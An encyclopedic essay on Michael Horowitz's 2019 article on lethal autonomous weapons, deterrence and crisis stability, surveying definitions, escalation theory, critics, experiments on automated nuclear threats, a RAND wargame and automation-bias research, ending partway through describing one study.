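# Michael Horowitz's "When speed kills": autonomous weapons, deterrence and crisis stability

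## The article and the question it asks

"When speed kills: Lethal autonomous weapon systems, deterrence and stability" is an article by the American political scientist Michael C. Horowitz on how weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves could make war more or less likely. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published it in September 2019 (volume 42, issue 6, pages 764–788). Horowitz directs Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute. After the article was published, he worked on the same subject at the Pentagon as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

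The article appeared in a special issue on emerging technologies and strategic stability, edited by the political scientists Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge. The other essays covered cyber weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles, 3D printing in nuclear programmes, the weak points of networked armies, and escalation during the Cold War. The editors thought the common view of new military technology was too gloomy, or at least too simple. According to Grauer (2020), who reviewed the whole issue in *Article Review 137*, most observers at the time expected such technology to set off arms races, reward whoever struck first in a crisis and make wars more costly.

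Their reasons are easiest to find in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* (Sechser, Narang and Talmadge 2022), the Routledge book that grew out of the issue and includes Horowitz's article as chapter 5. In the introduction, the editors argue that most inventions change war less than people expect. Poison gas looked revolutionary in the First World War but proved less practical than ordinary explosives. Barbed wire and machine guns stopped offensives until tanks overcame them. But the editors also grant that ballistic and cruise missiles may have made the world less stable, because they shortened the time leaders had to decide in a crisis and raised the fear of a sudden disarming strike. Horowitz in effect asks whether autonomous weapons will have a similar effect, and under what conditions.

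### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The title's "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS, is the term diplomats use in talks at the United Nations. The US Department of Defense uses "autonomous weapon system" and has had a written definition since 2012. The current wording took effect in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). To engage a target is to attack it. The version in force when Horowitz wrote used "human operator" instead of "operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new text otherwise kept the old definition.

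This definition depends on what the weapon can do, so a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person is watching it and can call it off. The Pentagon expressly includes such "operator-supervised" systems. A machine that follows fixed rules written decades ago can also qualify, even though it has no artificial intelligence in the modern sense.

The close-in gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles is an example. Its radar finds a fast-approaching object, tracks it and predicts where it will be a moment later, and the gun fires. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, too little time for a sailor to study the radar picture and approve each burst. The crew therefore decides earlier, when it switches the gun to automatic, and after that can only stop it. The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft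 and missiles, can also detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any person could. The Pentagon fielded both in the 1980s. They already operate at what specialists call machine speed, a pace of detecting, deciding and firing too fast for a person to judge each step.

People still talk about autonomous weapons as something to come because autonomy comes in degrees. The ship's gun protects one vessel, for a few seconds at a time, against objects that look and move like missiles. A drone that spent days over a city looking for enemy fighters would have to make far more choices, and harder ones, about whom to attack. Both fit the Pentagon's definition, but the Pentagon treats them differently. The directive that contains the definition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and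 again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they aim at equipment and munitions rather than at people.

In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, distinguish autonomous weapons from software that only recommends targets. They divide a military operation into stages. Leaders first decide to begin it. Commanders and their staffs then work out what to attack, and some armed forces use AI at this stage to find and suggest possible targets, as US Central Command did with the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. Operators then use weapons, which may be autonomous to varying degrees, against the targets that people have chosen. Horowitz and Kahn therefore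 don't count the software used in the second stage as a weapon, however much it influences what follows.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't account for people who defer to machines when choosing targets. An officer who is tired or short of time may approve every target on the screen without checking. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgment. When this happens, people lose control over the choice of targets even if none of the weapons are autonomous. An article about autonomous weapons therefore covers only some of the ways machines can displace human decisions in war.

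Horowitz and Kahn mainly complain that the public debate still has no shared definition of autonomous weapons. Some people use the term for a cruise missile that can navigate without satellites, others for a robot that decides for itself whom to kill. The confusion has practical effects. Horowitz and Kahn write that this year's public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the difference between the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's own term. Negotiators in Geneva took up the question a decade ago, but they have only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons and have not yet defined them.

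The disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon is not new. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2015), a Washington think tank, reported from a UN meeting that some participants counted existing systems as autonomous weapons, while Britain said that no such weapons existed and that they might never exist. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found the same lack of agreement and proposed updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

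Horowitz and Kahn suggest asking how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and attacking targets, rather than whether it is autonomous. This describes the engineering better than a yes or no does. It is less helpful to anyone drafting a law or treaty, who must still pick a point on the scale to define which weapons the rule covers.

The choice of definition also affects how to read the 2019 article. If the Patriot and the ship's gun count as autonomous weapons, armed forces have used such weapons for some forty years, and their record is evidence about stability. If the term covers only weapons that roam widely and choose among many kinds of target, there was very little record in 2019, and any forecast had to rely on analogy.

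### Deterrence, stability and escalation

The rest of the article's vocabulary comes from the study of nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an adversary that it would lose more than it gained. For example, a government that could seize a disputed island holds back because it expects to lose more ships than the island is worth. Deterrence works only if the adversary believes that the defender can and will inflict those losses. Sechser and colleagues describe a common view that technologies strengthen deterrence when they let a state inflict heavy losses and weaken it when they permit surprise and hide information from the enemy, and autonomous weapons could plausibly have both effects.

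Strategic stability is harder to define. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, takes it to mean that two or more countries see the balance of power between them as stable, so that neither needs to start or escalate a war unless it does so deliberately. War remains possible under this definition, because a state may still decide that its core interests leave it no other choice. Stability rules out a war that neither side wanted but both felt driven into. Between nuclear powers, stability depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, because an enemy that cannot escape retaliation has little to gain from striking first.

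Other writers define strategic stability more narrowly. The introduction to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the journal issue in which Horowitz's 2026 article appeared, limits the term to nuclear weapons: rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to use them during a conflict. Definitions also varied in the 2019 special issue. Its editors deliberately took a broad view and split strategic stability into the absence of incentives to race for arms in peacetime, to strike first in a crisis, and to escalate once a war has begun. Several contributors used their own definitions, and Grauer objected that this makes the findings difficult to combine. The essays give no common answer on whether a weapon that calms crises but makes wars more likely to spread increases or reduces strategic stability, so it is safer to consider each outcome separately.

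Crisis instability is the pressure during a confrontation to strike first for fear of being struck first. It can arise even when both governments would prefer peace. Suppose each has missiles that could destroy the other's on the ground. Both know that waiting is dangerous and that the other side knows it too. A false warning, or an exercise that looks like preparation for an attack, may then be enough to start a war.

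Escalation, the growth of a conflict in violence or extent, differs according to what the people responsible meant to do:

- Deliberate escalation is a step that a government takes knowing that it will widen or intensify the conflict. In February 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare although its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war. They gambled that Britain would collapse first.
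- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect or intend the adversary to see it as escalatory. In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces advanced into North Korea. Washington did not regard this as a threat to China, but Beijing did, and sent in its army.
- Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. The world came close to it in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction.

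The differences matter because deterrence works by influencing decisions. A threat of retaliation may persuade a government not to escalate on purpose, but it cannot prevent a software fault, and it helps little when a government fails to see that its next move will cross a line the other side cares about. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, listed human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

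### How Horowitz set up the inquiry

In the article's abstract, Horowitz presents autonomous weapons as one possible military use of narrow AI, which is software built for a particular task. He considered their effect on international security an urgent subject because major powers, middle powers and non-state armed groups were all researching them. He examines how such weapons may speed up operations and reduce human control over battlefield decisions.

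Speed and loss of control often go together. The crew of the ship's gun, for example, gives up control of each shot because there is no time to exercise it. But either can occur without the other. An underwater drone that patrols for weeks beyond the reach of radio may move slowly, but its owners still can't recall it. When an officer picks a building and fires a very fast missile at it, a person has still chosen the target. Slowing weapons down would therefore not by itself restore control over them.

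Horowitz adds a further condition to these properties, uncertainty. It arises because nobody yet knew what military AI would be able to do, and because outsiders can't easily see how it is programmed. An analyst with satellite photographs can count tanks and estimate the range of their guns, but two drones that look identical may follow quite different rules about when to fire, and their owner can change those rules without altering anything visible. A government facing such drones has to guess how they will behave, and may also be unsure how its own weapons will behave when they meet an enemy's.

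Horowitz examines several outcomes that the two properties could lead to under this uncertainty. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which summarizes a talk he gave on the paper at Oxford in June 2019, sorts them into two groups. The first concerns the development and deployment of the weapons, including arms races. The second concerns the stability of deterrence, including strategic stability, the risk of crisis instability, and escalation in wartime. The outcomes match the special issue's division into peacetime, crisis and war fairly closely, although Grauer discusses Horowitz's essay under only the first two headings and says that only Talmadge deals directly with escalation in war.

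Horowitz uses a traditional method, drawing on classic research in security studies and examples from military history. The abstract mentions neither new data nor a formal model. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe did build a formal model for their article on cyber weapons in the same issue. Grauer observes that they treat the effects of the technologies they study as complex but knowable, while Horowitz is more guarded. His method was a reasonable way to study weapons that mostly did not exist yet. Theory and history can show how speed might push a government towards striking first and what might hold it back, but not how often either would happen or which pressure would usually be stronger. Evidence has remained scarce, at least for nuclear forces, where Horowitz writes in his 2026 article that the integration of AI is still at too early a stage for an empirical assessment of its effect on strategic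 stability.

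## How speed and reduced human control could turn a crisis into war

According to Grauer, Horowitz argued in his 2019 article that the speed of autonomous weapons could give a government a reason to attack first in a crisis, but that doubts about how the weapons would behave could also hold it back. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green traced in more detail how the pressure to attack could build up and spread from conventional (non-nuclear) weapons to nuclear ones.

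### Why waiting could become more dangerous

The process starts with small advantages. An autonomous aircraft might dodge a missile that would have hit a piloted one, or win a dogfight because it reacts first. A force made up mostly of such machines would gain a little in every encounter, so its commanders could begin the next operation while an opponent relying on people was still dealing with the last one.

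The same speed means a quicker defeat for the side that falls behind. Horowitz made this point at a seminar held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, according to Sullivan's *NTI Seminar*. In a slower war, a government that loses its first battles has days or weeks to bring up reserves, call on allies or ask for peace terms. At machine speed, it might lose most of its air force before ministers had agreed on what was happening. Horowitz and his co-authors add that leaders could fall too far behind events to recognise a coming defeat.

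A hypothetical example, not taken from Horowitz's paper, shows how fear of attack could tempt a government to strike first. Suppose two rivals in a crisis can each strike now or wait. A government that strikes first loses 30, in arbitrary units, whatever its rival does. A government that waits loses nothing if its rival also waits, but 40 if its rival strikes. If *p* is the chance that the rival will strike, the average loss from waiting is 40 × *p*, so striking looks better once *p* exceeds 30/40, or 75%.

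Now suppose that machine speed raises the harm from being struck from 40 to 120, because the victim has no time to recover. The threshold falls to 30/120, or 25%. Neither government wants war more than before, and both would still do best if both waited. But a leader who put the chance of attack at 50% would now strike instead of waiting.

Each government can also work out its rival's threshold, which adds to its fear. Suppose one government puts the chance of attack at 20% and so intends to wait. It knows that its rival will strike once the rival's own estimate passes 25%, and that an unanswered call or a badly timed exercise might raise it that far, so 20% now seems too low. The rival reasons in the same way, and both estimates climb. With thresholds of 75%, the same worries would probably have died down, because neither side would have expected a little extra fear to make the other attack.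 "When speed kills" cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of a "premium on haste". It also notes that reacting at machine speed may help a country that does it alone, but leave both sides worse off when both do it.

Better computers don't necessarily improve the estimate of *p*. During the Cold War the KGB built a program called VRYAN to warn Soviet leaders when the balance of forces had shifted so far that they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted what the leaders already feared, and Horowitz and colleagues describe how the results made the leaders more afraid.

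Striking first is less attractive when the other side's forces can survive the attack and retaliate. If retaliation raises the losses from striking first from 30 to 110, while the losses from being struck stay at 120, a leader would have to think an attack about 92% likely before striking first became the better choice. If the two losses are equal, striking first is never the better choice, however likely an attack seems. So speed is most dangerous where forces are exposed, for example where a country parks its aircraft in the open at a few large bases. Governments can reduce that exposure without slowing their weapons.

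### From a conventional war to nuclear forces

Most of Horowitz's later writing on speed concerns nuclear weapons. In his 2026 article, he cites "When speed kills" (2019) when he argues that faster conventional warfare puts pressure on national command systems. Leaders may fear that they will lose too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, or that an attack will kill them first.

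Governments under pressure to act faster could respond in several risky ways. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed, so a false alarm can start a nuclear war. Under pre-delegation, leaders authorise commanders in advance to launch in certain circumstances, which increases the number of people who could do so by mistake. A government could also adopt a doctrine of pre-emption and strike as soon as it believes an attack is coming, or automate more of the launch process. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, could create similar pressure. Horowitz thinks AI differs because it combines speed with the temptation to leave the judgment to an algorithm.

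A conventional campaign could also damage nuclear forces directly. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer point out that swarms of small drones could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes these forces depend on. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence of disarming a nuclear power this way, but expect the possibility alone to make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. An autonomous weapon sent against an ordinary command post might also accidentally hit one that controls nuclear missiles as well, and the victim would have little time to work out whether the strike was a mistake.

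Horowitz and colleagues doubt that autonomous systems will soon make a disarming strike practical. The attacker would have to find and track every missile submarine and mobile launcher, pass on their positions and hit them all at nearly the same time. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited power and slow communications. A single surviving missile could still destroy a city. But a government that wrongly believed its missiles were vulnerable could still put them on alert or delegate the authority to launch them.

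In 2026 Horowitz himself raised several objections to the speed argument. One is that nuclear-armed countries already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions under severe time pressure, so a fast defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence, except in countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. This is convincing for a country that could lose a conventional battle and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. But some countries plan for defeat by threatening to use nuclear weapons early. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that Russia and Pakistan had both indicated that they might use limited nuclear strikes to end a war they were losing. A faster defeat would bring such a country sooner to the point where its plans call for using nuclear weapons.

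Horowitz doubts that governments would take the next step and hand over authority, because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of escalation. The American military has already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to prove that a system is safe, and in 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that many governments will let a machine launch nuclear missiles, but a weaker reason to dismiss launch on warning or pre-delegation, since people still give the order under both. President Eisenhower delegated nuclear authority to some American commanders in the 1950s.

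Competition may also weaken the preference for human control, particularly over conventional weapons. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber warfare. Altmann and Sauer report that he then conceded the Pentagon might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate.

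Horowitz's third objection is that speed can give leaders more time. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to interpret the warning and may notice that it is false. Better surveillance could also reassure them that no surprise attack is under way. This is a good point, because a country can adopt fast detection without fast firing. But how much time leaders gain depends on the rival. If a sensor saves two minutes and the rival's new missile arrives five minutes sooner, leaders have three minutes less than before.

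Even delegation can sometimes reduce the pressure to strike. According to former Soviet officers, Perimeter, a partly automated system for ensuring retaliation after a nuclear attack, was meant to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves. If they were confident that someone would retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

Much therefore depends on how secure a country believes its second-strike capability is. Horowitz expects a confident nuclear power to take fewer risks with AI, and thinks that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting. China was a worrying case in 2019, when Horowitz and colleagues wrote that its officials feared missing a real attack more than reacting to a false one. In the example, a government behaves this way when it assigns a very large loss to being struck.

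Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, disputes the last step, from fear to a nuclear first strike, in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021). He regards "use it or lose it" as a false dilemma. Leaders in a crisis have more options than suffering a disarming attack or launching one, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest option they have. The calculation above has the same weakness, because it allows only two choices. If leaders could also settle the crisis through a concession with a loss of 20, that would be better than a first strike with a loss of 30 at any level of fear.

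This is the most damaging objection to the nuclear part of the argument, but it does less to weaken the earlier steps. A government too cautious to fire a nuclear missile may still bomb an airfield, or put its forces on a higher alert that frightens the other side. Concessions also take time to negotiate, which leaders would lack if the fighting had already begun at machine speed.

### When nobody can stop the exchange

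So far, a leader has always decided to strike. Reduced human control adds the danger that shooting will begin or spread without any leader choosing it.

One cause is brittle software, which works well in the conditions its makers expected and fails badly outside them. In 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. More testing reduces such errors, but Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic except for very narrow tasks. NASA came close with the space shuttle, at great expense, but the shuttle's software had only about 500,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million for the F-35 fighter.

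The F-22 pilots were able to turn round and follow their tanker aircraft home. People can often contain a fault if there is some slack between it and its consequences. Engineers and sociologists call a system tightly coupled when it has little slack and one action sets off the next before anyone can step in. Automation tends to tighten the coupling. A weapon with permission to fire may do so before its operator sees that anything is wrong. Nobody can correct an error during the mission if the weapon has lost contact, as United Nations University observes of AI built into missiles and submarines.

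A crisis is even harder to control when both sides use autonomous systems. Altmann and Sauer imagine a severe political crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms close to each other. Each swarm has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or by firing back before it is destroyed. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires. The other side's software detects a real attack and responds. Both systems have followed their programming, and the officers on each side learn of the battle only after it has started. The countries could not have tested how their swarms would interact, because neither would share its software with the other.

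Commercial software has produced milder versions of this. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for an out-of-print biology textbook. One program kept its price just below the competitor's, while the other stayed about 27% above. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about a quarter in every round, until the book cost $23.7 million. Automated trading also played an essential part in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes. In that case, circuit breakers set up by the market authorities suspended trading.

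No authority can suspend a battle between two hostile armies. For that reason, Paul Scharre, who wrote the 2019 paper with Horowitz and earlier led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of "flash wars" in an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. But he also said that it might take several decades for war to become too fast for people to keep up with.

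The comparison with markets exaggerates the danger in one respect. A trading program can repeat its mistake as long as the market is open, but a drone runs out of batteries and ammunition. Two swarms might destroy each other in a minute and leave nothing nearby to continue the fight, and someone would then have to decide whether to send more. Uncontrolled interaction between machines could plausibly start a battle and make it grow beyond what either side intended, but people would usually have to decide to escalate it into a general war. They would be angry and badly informed, and might believe that the other side had attacked on purpose.

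The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows what a person can contribute at such a moment. The warning system reported five American missile launches with the highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later said he thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He felt that something was wrong, and he also reasoned that the United States would hardly begin a nuclear war with five missiles. This reasoning relied on knowledge of war and politics that nobody had programmed into the warning system.

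The system used no machine learning, the technique by which software learns from examples, so the incident isn't evidence of how often modern AI would make such mistakes. Horowitz worries that AI might remove the human check. Engineers would have to train a modern warning system on simulated attacks, because there is almost no real data, and a government that trusted the result might employ fewer watch officers or none. Keeping the officer is not enough if he simply believes the screen. In 2003, the crews of Patriot missile batteries made the final decision to fire when they shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display should show what the sensor measured, which in Petrov's case was a flash of light, and leave the officer to interpret it.

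Petrov also had several minutes. Cold War missiles took ten to thirty minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, as Altmann and Sauer point out, so officers had time to check false alarms. The supervisor of a swarm might have less than a second. A human check on an autonomous weapon would therefore have to come earlier, when commanders decide where to send it and what it may fire at. They could keep two swarms far enough apart for a mistake to do no harm.

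Altmann and Sauer are much more pessimistic than Horowitz. They conclude that autonomous weapons are bound to increase crisis instability and the risk of escalation, and they want governments to ban the weapons. Besides accidents, they expect an increase in deliberate attacks, because swarms would be cheap, hard to defend against and put no pilots at risk. They accept that none of these qualities would be enough alone, and that their escalation argument doesn't apply where only one side has such weapons.

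The two accounts differ mainly over the effect of unpredictability. In the 2019 article, as Grauer summarises it, uncertainty about both sides' weapons may make a government hesitate to strike. Altmann and Sauer argue that the same uncertainty makes a crisis more dangerous. Both can be right at different times. Uncertainty can restrain leaders while they are still deciding whether to attack or to send swarms towards a border, but once they have deployed the swarms with permission to fire, the programmers' doubts won't stop the software from firing. Leaders who overestimate their systems' reliability also lack this restraint, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that they will take risks they don't understand.

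### How much depends on politics

More broadly, Kroenig objects that writers on this subject treat countries as interchangeable holders of weapons. He argues that governments use new technology for aims they already have. He expects it to reinforce stability when the United States and its allies have it, because they want to preserve the existing order, and to threaten stability when Russia and China have it, because they want to change that order. In his view, the most likely path to nuclear war begins when Russia or China believes that new weapons will let it seize a neighbour's territory, and the United States comes to the neighbour's defence.

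Kroenig is right that a fast weapon does not give two friendly countries a reason to fight. France has little reason to fear British drones, however quickly they react. But his argument relies on American intentions, and a rival's fear of fast defeat depends on what it believes those intentions are. Chinese officials may expect Washington to attack first even if Kroenig finds that extremely difficult to imagine. And once a regional war of the kind he describes has begun, both sides would face the time pressure that worries Horowitz.

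Caitlin Talmadge took up a similar question in the 2019 special issue, examining how nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the means of attacking command systems affected escalation in the Cold War. According to Grauer, she found that these technologies rarely created a reason to escalate on their own. More often they accelerated pressures that came from political and military decisions, including the decision to develop the weapons. This is better evidence than an analogy with share prices. But the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and people decided when to fire most of the weapons she studied, so the finding can't settle what happens when software makes that choice.

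Her result suggests reading Horowitz's argument about speed as an account of what could make an existing quarrel harder to control. On that reading, the first steps are convincing. Faster weapons make waiting riskier for a country whose forces are exposed, and its rival knows this. The pressure to launch on warning or delegate authority is also real, though mainly for nuclear powers that doubt they could retaliate. The final step, in which a government starts a nuclear war because it fears losing a conventional one, is the weakest, since leaders would have to overlook every less dangerous choice. Kroenig's objection does not rule out an unintended clash between machines, which could begin without any such decision.

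## What later experiments and Horowitz's own revision add

### Why giving up control can make a threat more believable

A government that gives up some control over its weapons risks a war it didn't choose, but, as Schelling explained, its threats may also become easier to believe. A rival with nuclear weapons may treat a nuclear threat as a bluff, because retaliation would probably destroy whoever carried it out. The government can instead make what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". It makes nuclear war more likely without promising to start one, for example by putting its forces on high alert, and waits for the rival to back down.

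The risk need not be large. Suppose the rival would lose 10 arbitrary units by giving way and 1,000 in a nuclear war. On average, standing firm is worse once the chance of war exceeds 10/1,000, or 1%.

Scholars often compare such a contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. The trick fails if the other driver doesn't see the wheel go, and both drivers die if they have both thrown out their wheels.

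Horowitz applied this idea to automation with Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University. In *Delegating Destruction* (*International Organization*, 2026), they argue that a machine can commit a government more firmly than older methods could. A leader who stakes his reputation on a public threat, or lets officers launch on their own authority, still depends on a person who may refuse to fire, whereas a computer takes the consequences of a nuclear war into account only if someone has programmed it to.

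Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system also known as Dead Hand, came close to this. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

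Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most accounts say it would have fired rockets to transmit the launch order to commanders. If the official in the bunker had to approve the launch, he could have refused, so the final decision was not automatic. Perimeter was of little use as a threat because the Soviet government kept it secret.

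### Testing an automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument on British respondents, who read about an imagined crisis in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, which Britain and the other NATO members have promised to defend. Putin warns that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries.

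In one version of the story, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI will launch the weapon automatically if its warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order and, in the second version, that the automatic system is on.

In September 2023, 800 members of the public took part. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked about 12 percentage points higher. They were also less willing to defy Putin, with about 20% strongly opposing an attack on the Russian forces, compared with 10.9% of those who read that he would decide himself. Even so, overall support for attacking remained between 42% and 47%.

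The automated version said that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This may have exaggerated the contrast, since a real system might let someone override it. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version, then repeated the experiment in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable. They were also less willing to attack, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

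The politicians' answers were more puzzling. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions in random order. As the theory predicts, they were about nine percentage points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, so greater belief in the threat was apparently not the reason.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. Because nobody can bargain with a computer, the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The nine-point gap among 117 MPs is also only about ten people, and every MP saw both versions, so they could have guessed what the researchers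 were comparing.

Schwartz and Horowitz found little sign that an automated threat has political drawbacks. Automating the threat did not significantly increase the public's support for military spending or for keeping Britain's own nuclear weapons, perhaps because any nuclear threat already had that effect. The public did think an accidental launch more likely, by about 13 points, while the MPs saw no significant difference. A leader who wanted to frighten an opponent might welcome the public's fear of accidents, because it gives the opponent another reason to back down.

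In the experiment, intelligence agencies vouched for the automated threat, an advantage it would rarely have in practice. A real government would have to convince its rival that the system was on and that nobody had kept a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about this could weaken the threat, citing "When speed kills". They suggest that a government could demonstrate the system or announce it publicly, but neither step would prove what the software would do in a crisis.

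The experiment also concerned nuclear launch, while the 2019 article is mainly about conventional autonomous weapons, so the result may not carry over. Automation makes a nuclear threat more believable because a sane leader would hesitate to carry it out. The same leader might readily shoot down an intruding aircraft, so a threat to do so is believable without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional deterrence to future research.

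### A crisis played with autonomous weapons

A wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, came closer to the conventional case. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted out an imagined conflict in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at that speed too.

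Players changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve, like the driver who throws away the steering wheel. According to a move-by-move account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, the American and Japanese side switched its warships' missile defences to fully autonomous operation during an exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands, and the Chinese side just watched. The signal may have been weak because an automatic defence threatens only attackers.

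The conflict began to escalate after China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move that made no sense to the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and Japan lost an uncrewed cargo ship. China then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Nobody had died by this point, but the United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets, causing further casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

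RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The Americans couldn't interpret a machine's plan, and the Chinese side may have thought that attacks on uncrewed craft carried little risk. Wong recalled that the first deaths then changed the mood of the game. None of these turning points obviously depended on a few seconds' difference in reaction time.

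The Sasakawa Peace Foundation also reports RAND's view that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. Human commanders can notice a mistake, and losing a drone creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. The United States and Japan were closer to this arrangement. China relied more on machines for decisions and had more people in the line of fire, which RAND considered the most dangerous combination. But the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, so a government that adopted it might feel pressure to abandon it during a war.

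One wargame can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that route is. To isolate the effect of machine speed, RAND would have had to run the same crisis many times, with and without autonomous weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. Players may attack in a crisis where the government they represent would keep negotiating.

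### When people defer to the machine

RAND's safer arrangement works only if the people in charge use their judgment. The Patriot accidents of 2003 showed how that judgment can fail. In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board, and in April another shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe had both failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine errors that began with a faulty automated aid and continued because the units were used to relying on the automatic settings.

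The crews could have held their fire, but they had very little time and their screens showed an incoming missile. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. People may therefore have less control over a weapon than its design suggests, and the loss is likely to be greatest when events move fast.

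In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied who is most likely to defer. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft.

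In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They also measured each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

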